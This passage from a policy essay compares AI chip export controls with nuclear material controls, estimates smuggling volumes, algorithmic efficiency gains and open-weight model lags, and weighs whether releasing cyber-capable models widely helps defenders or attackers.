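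The quantity also helps. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, and a thief could carry that in a car. A developer needs far more chips. An H100, an Nvidia chip that was among the best available in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Suppose a developer gets 40% of that in practice, trains for 90 days, and wants to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. It would need

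10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

A data centre of that size uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide completely. Losing a hundred chips to smugglers would hardly matter for training.

Smugglers have moved far more than a hundred chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 had all been H100s in one place, they could have trained four models of the size above at once. But smuggled chips are of different types and go to different buyers, and the wide range shows how little anyone knows about the trade. Nuclear inspectors would still regard losses on this scale as a collapse of the system.

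American politicians are still pursuing chip controls. In December 2026 Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over concerns that the Chinese government may have obtained more powerful chips, AP reported. Wiblin expects members of both parties to support stronger controls and action against smuggling, which makes these measures the part of the nuclear model most likely to become law.

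Better training methods weaken the control from another direction. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If C₀ is the computing needed today and h is the halving time in months, the amount needed after t months is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

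A group with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level when C(t) has fallen to C₀/100. With h = 8, that takes

t = 8 × log₂ 100 ≈ 53 months

or a little over four years. The estimate's uncertainty range for h, from five to 14 months, gives anything from under three years to almost eight. The group would also have to learn the better methods, some of which companies keep secret, and the trend may not continue.

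Better algorithms can reduce the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability, but uranium enrichment has no equivalent. For given concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed and waste, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium always takes the same number of separative work units. Engineers have made each unit cheaper, as chipmakers have made computing cheaper, but a better method can't reduce the number of units needed.

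Restricting chips is also a poor way to control models that already exist. Unlike the uranium used up in a bomb, a model's weights can be copied without limit, and running a copy takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train the model. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival who has to train a leading model from scratch and limit how many copies a rival can run, but they do little to stop a criminal who downloads a model from using it.

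The gap between American and Chinese developers is the evidence to watch. IAPS's *After Mythos* put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A gap that grew as enforcement improved would support the argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. A leading model from a company that demonstrably had few advanced chips would support that of Horowitz and Kahn. A steady gap would be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies might be keeping up through better methods, smuggled chips, or training on the answers of American models.

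### How long does a restriction last?

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, even though Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project. Leads in AI are shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months for attacks on software.

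These lags are much shorter than the four years in the calculation above because they measure something else. Most of the companies that publish strong open-weight models have plenty of chips and expertise, so chip controls would slow them only if the controls cut deeply into their supply. A rule against publishing weights could lengthen the lag for criminals without slowing research. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in current regulation. But one country's rule would not bind publishers elsewhere, and anyone could still download their models.

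The estimates are also uncertain. Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, so a follower may look closer on tests than it is in practical work. The lag is also usually measured from the date a company announces a model, and the company may have had the capability for months before that. IAPS's figure for China is longer than Epoch AI's for open-weight models, although Chinese companies publish some of the strongest of these. The two organisations probably measured the lag differently, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a meaningful result.

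Whether four to seven months is useful depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every m months. After a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable is

u = 2^(−L/m)

The values of m below are invented but cover a plausible range, from a self-updating browser to industrial equipment that is hard to switch off.

| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
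|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% |

A short delay helps a great deal with software that updates itself but is almost no help with old equipment. Extending the lag from four months to seven would help most in the middle row. A hospital or power company with old machines, as in the last row, would do better to disconnect them from the internet and keep good backups, the kind of measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

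AISI could directly test Toner's view that restriction provides only a short delay. It could run the best open-weight models through its simulated network, "The Last Ones", and record when one first matches Mythos Preview's original result. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by AISI's estimated lag, an open-weight model with similar attack skills should appear between August and November. A match within seven months would favour Toner's view. If none came for two years, a longer policy of restriction would look much more practical.

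### Does defence improve if everyone has the capability?

Wide access brings in defenders no company would think to invite, such as Otto, the reporter who found a flaw in a website plugin. A small charity could also use a free model to check its own website without applying to a trusted-access programme.

Attackers gain from the same release, and they often need less time than defenders. A defender has to find the important flaws, patch them without breaking anything else and persuade people to install the patches, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not patched. Mythos turned some published Windows patches into working attacks within hours, so a model with that skill would be dangerous if the public could use it, even if every software company had it too.

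In the long run, defenders may still have the advantage, as Anthropic's researchers expect. A given model can find only a limited number of serious flaws in a piece of software, and once developers check each new version with that model before release, an attacker with the same model should find little. This argument applies to new and well-maintained software. It gives little indication of how bad the transition would be, or of how secure a program would be after its maker has gone out of business.

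Biology offers less hope of such an end point, because nobody can patch the human immune system against every possible virus. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, almost eleven months passed before a Western regulator authorised a vaccine, and that was unusually fast. Giving everyone a model that could design a dangerous virus would increase the number of potential attackers far more than it would speed up vaccination. The argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is most persuasive here, if models really can give attackers such help. The 2025 trial with novices found no clear sign that they can, though newer models may do better.

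Defenses against biological weapons therefore have to target other stages of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and hospitals can watch for unusual infections. These measures would be worth having even if nobody used AI to make a weapon, because natural epidemics and attacks planned without AI would still be a threat.

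Researchers could learn which side is right about software by comparing successful break-ins at similar organisations before and after a powerful model becomes free to download. If break-ins rose for a few months and then fell below their old level, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. A lasting rise, especially among hospitals and small firms that cannot repair their systems quickly, would favour restriction. If Toner is right, organisations with early access should suffer fewer break-ins after the release than comparable ones without it. Large banks and technology companies were already better protected than most, so a fair comparison would have to match members of Project Glasswing with organisations that had similar budgets and security teams but were still waiting to join.
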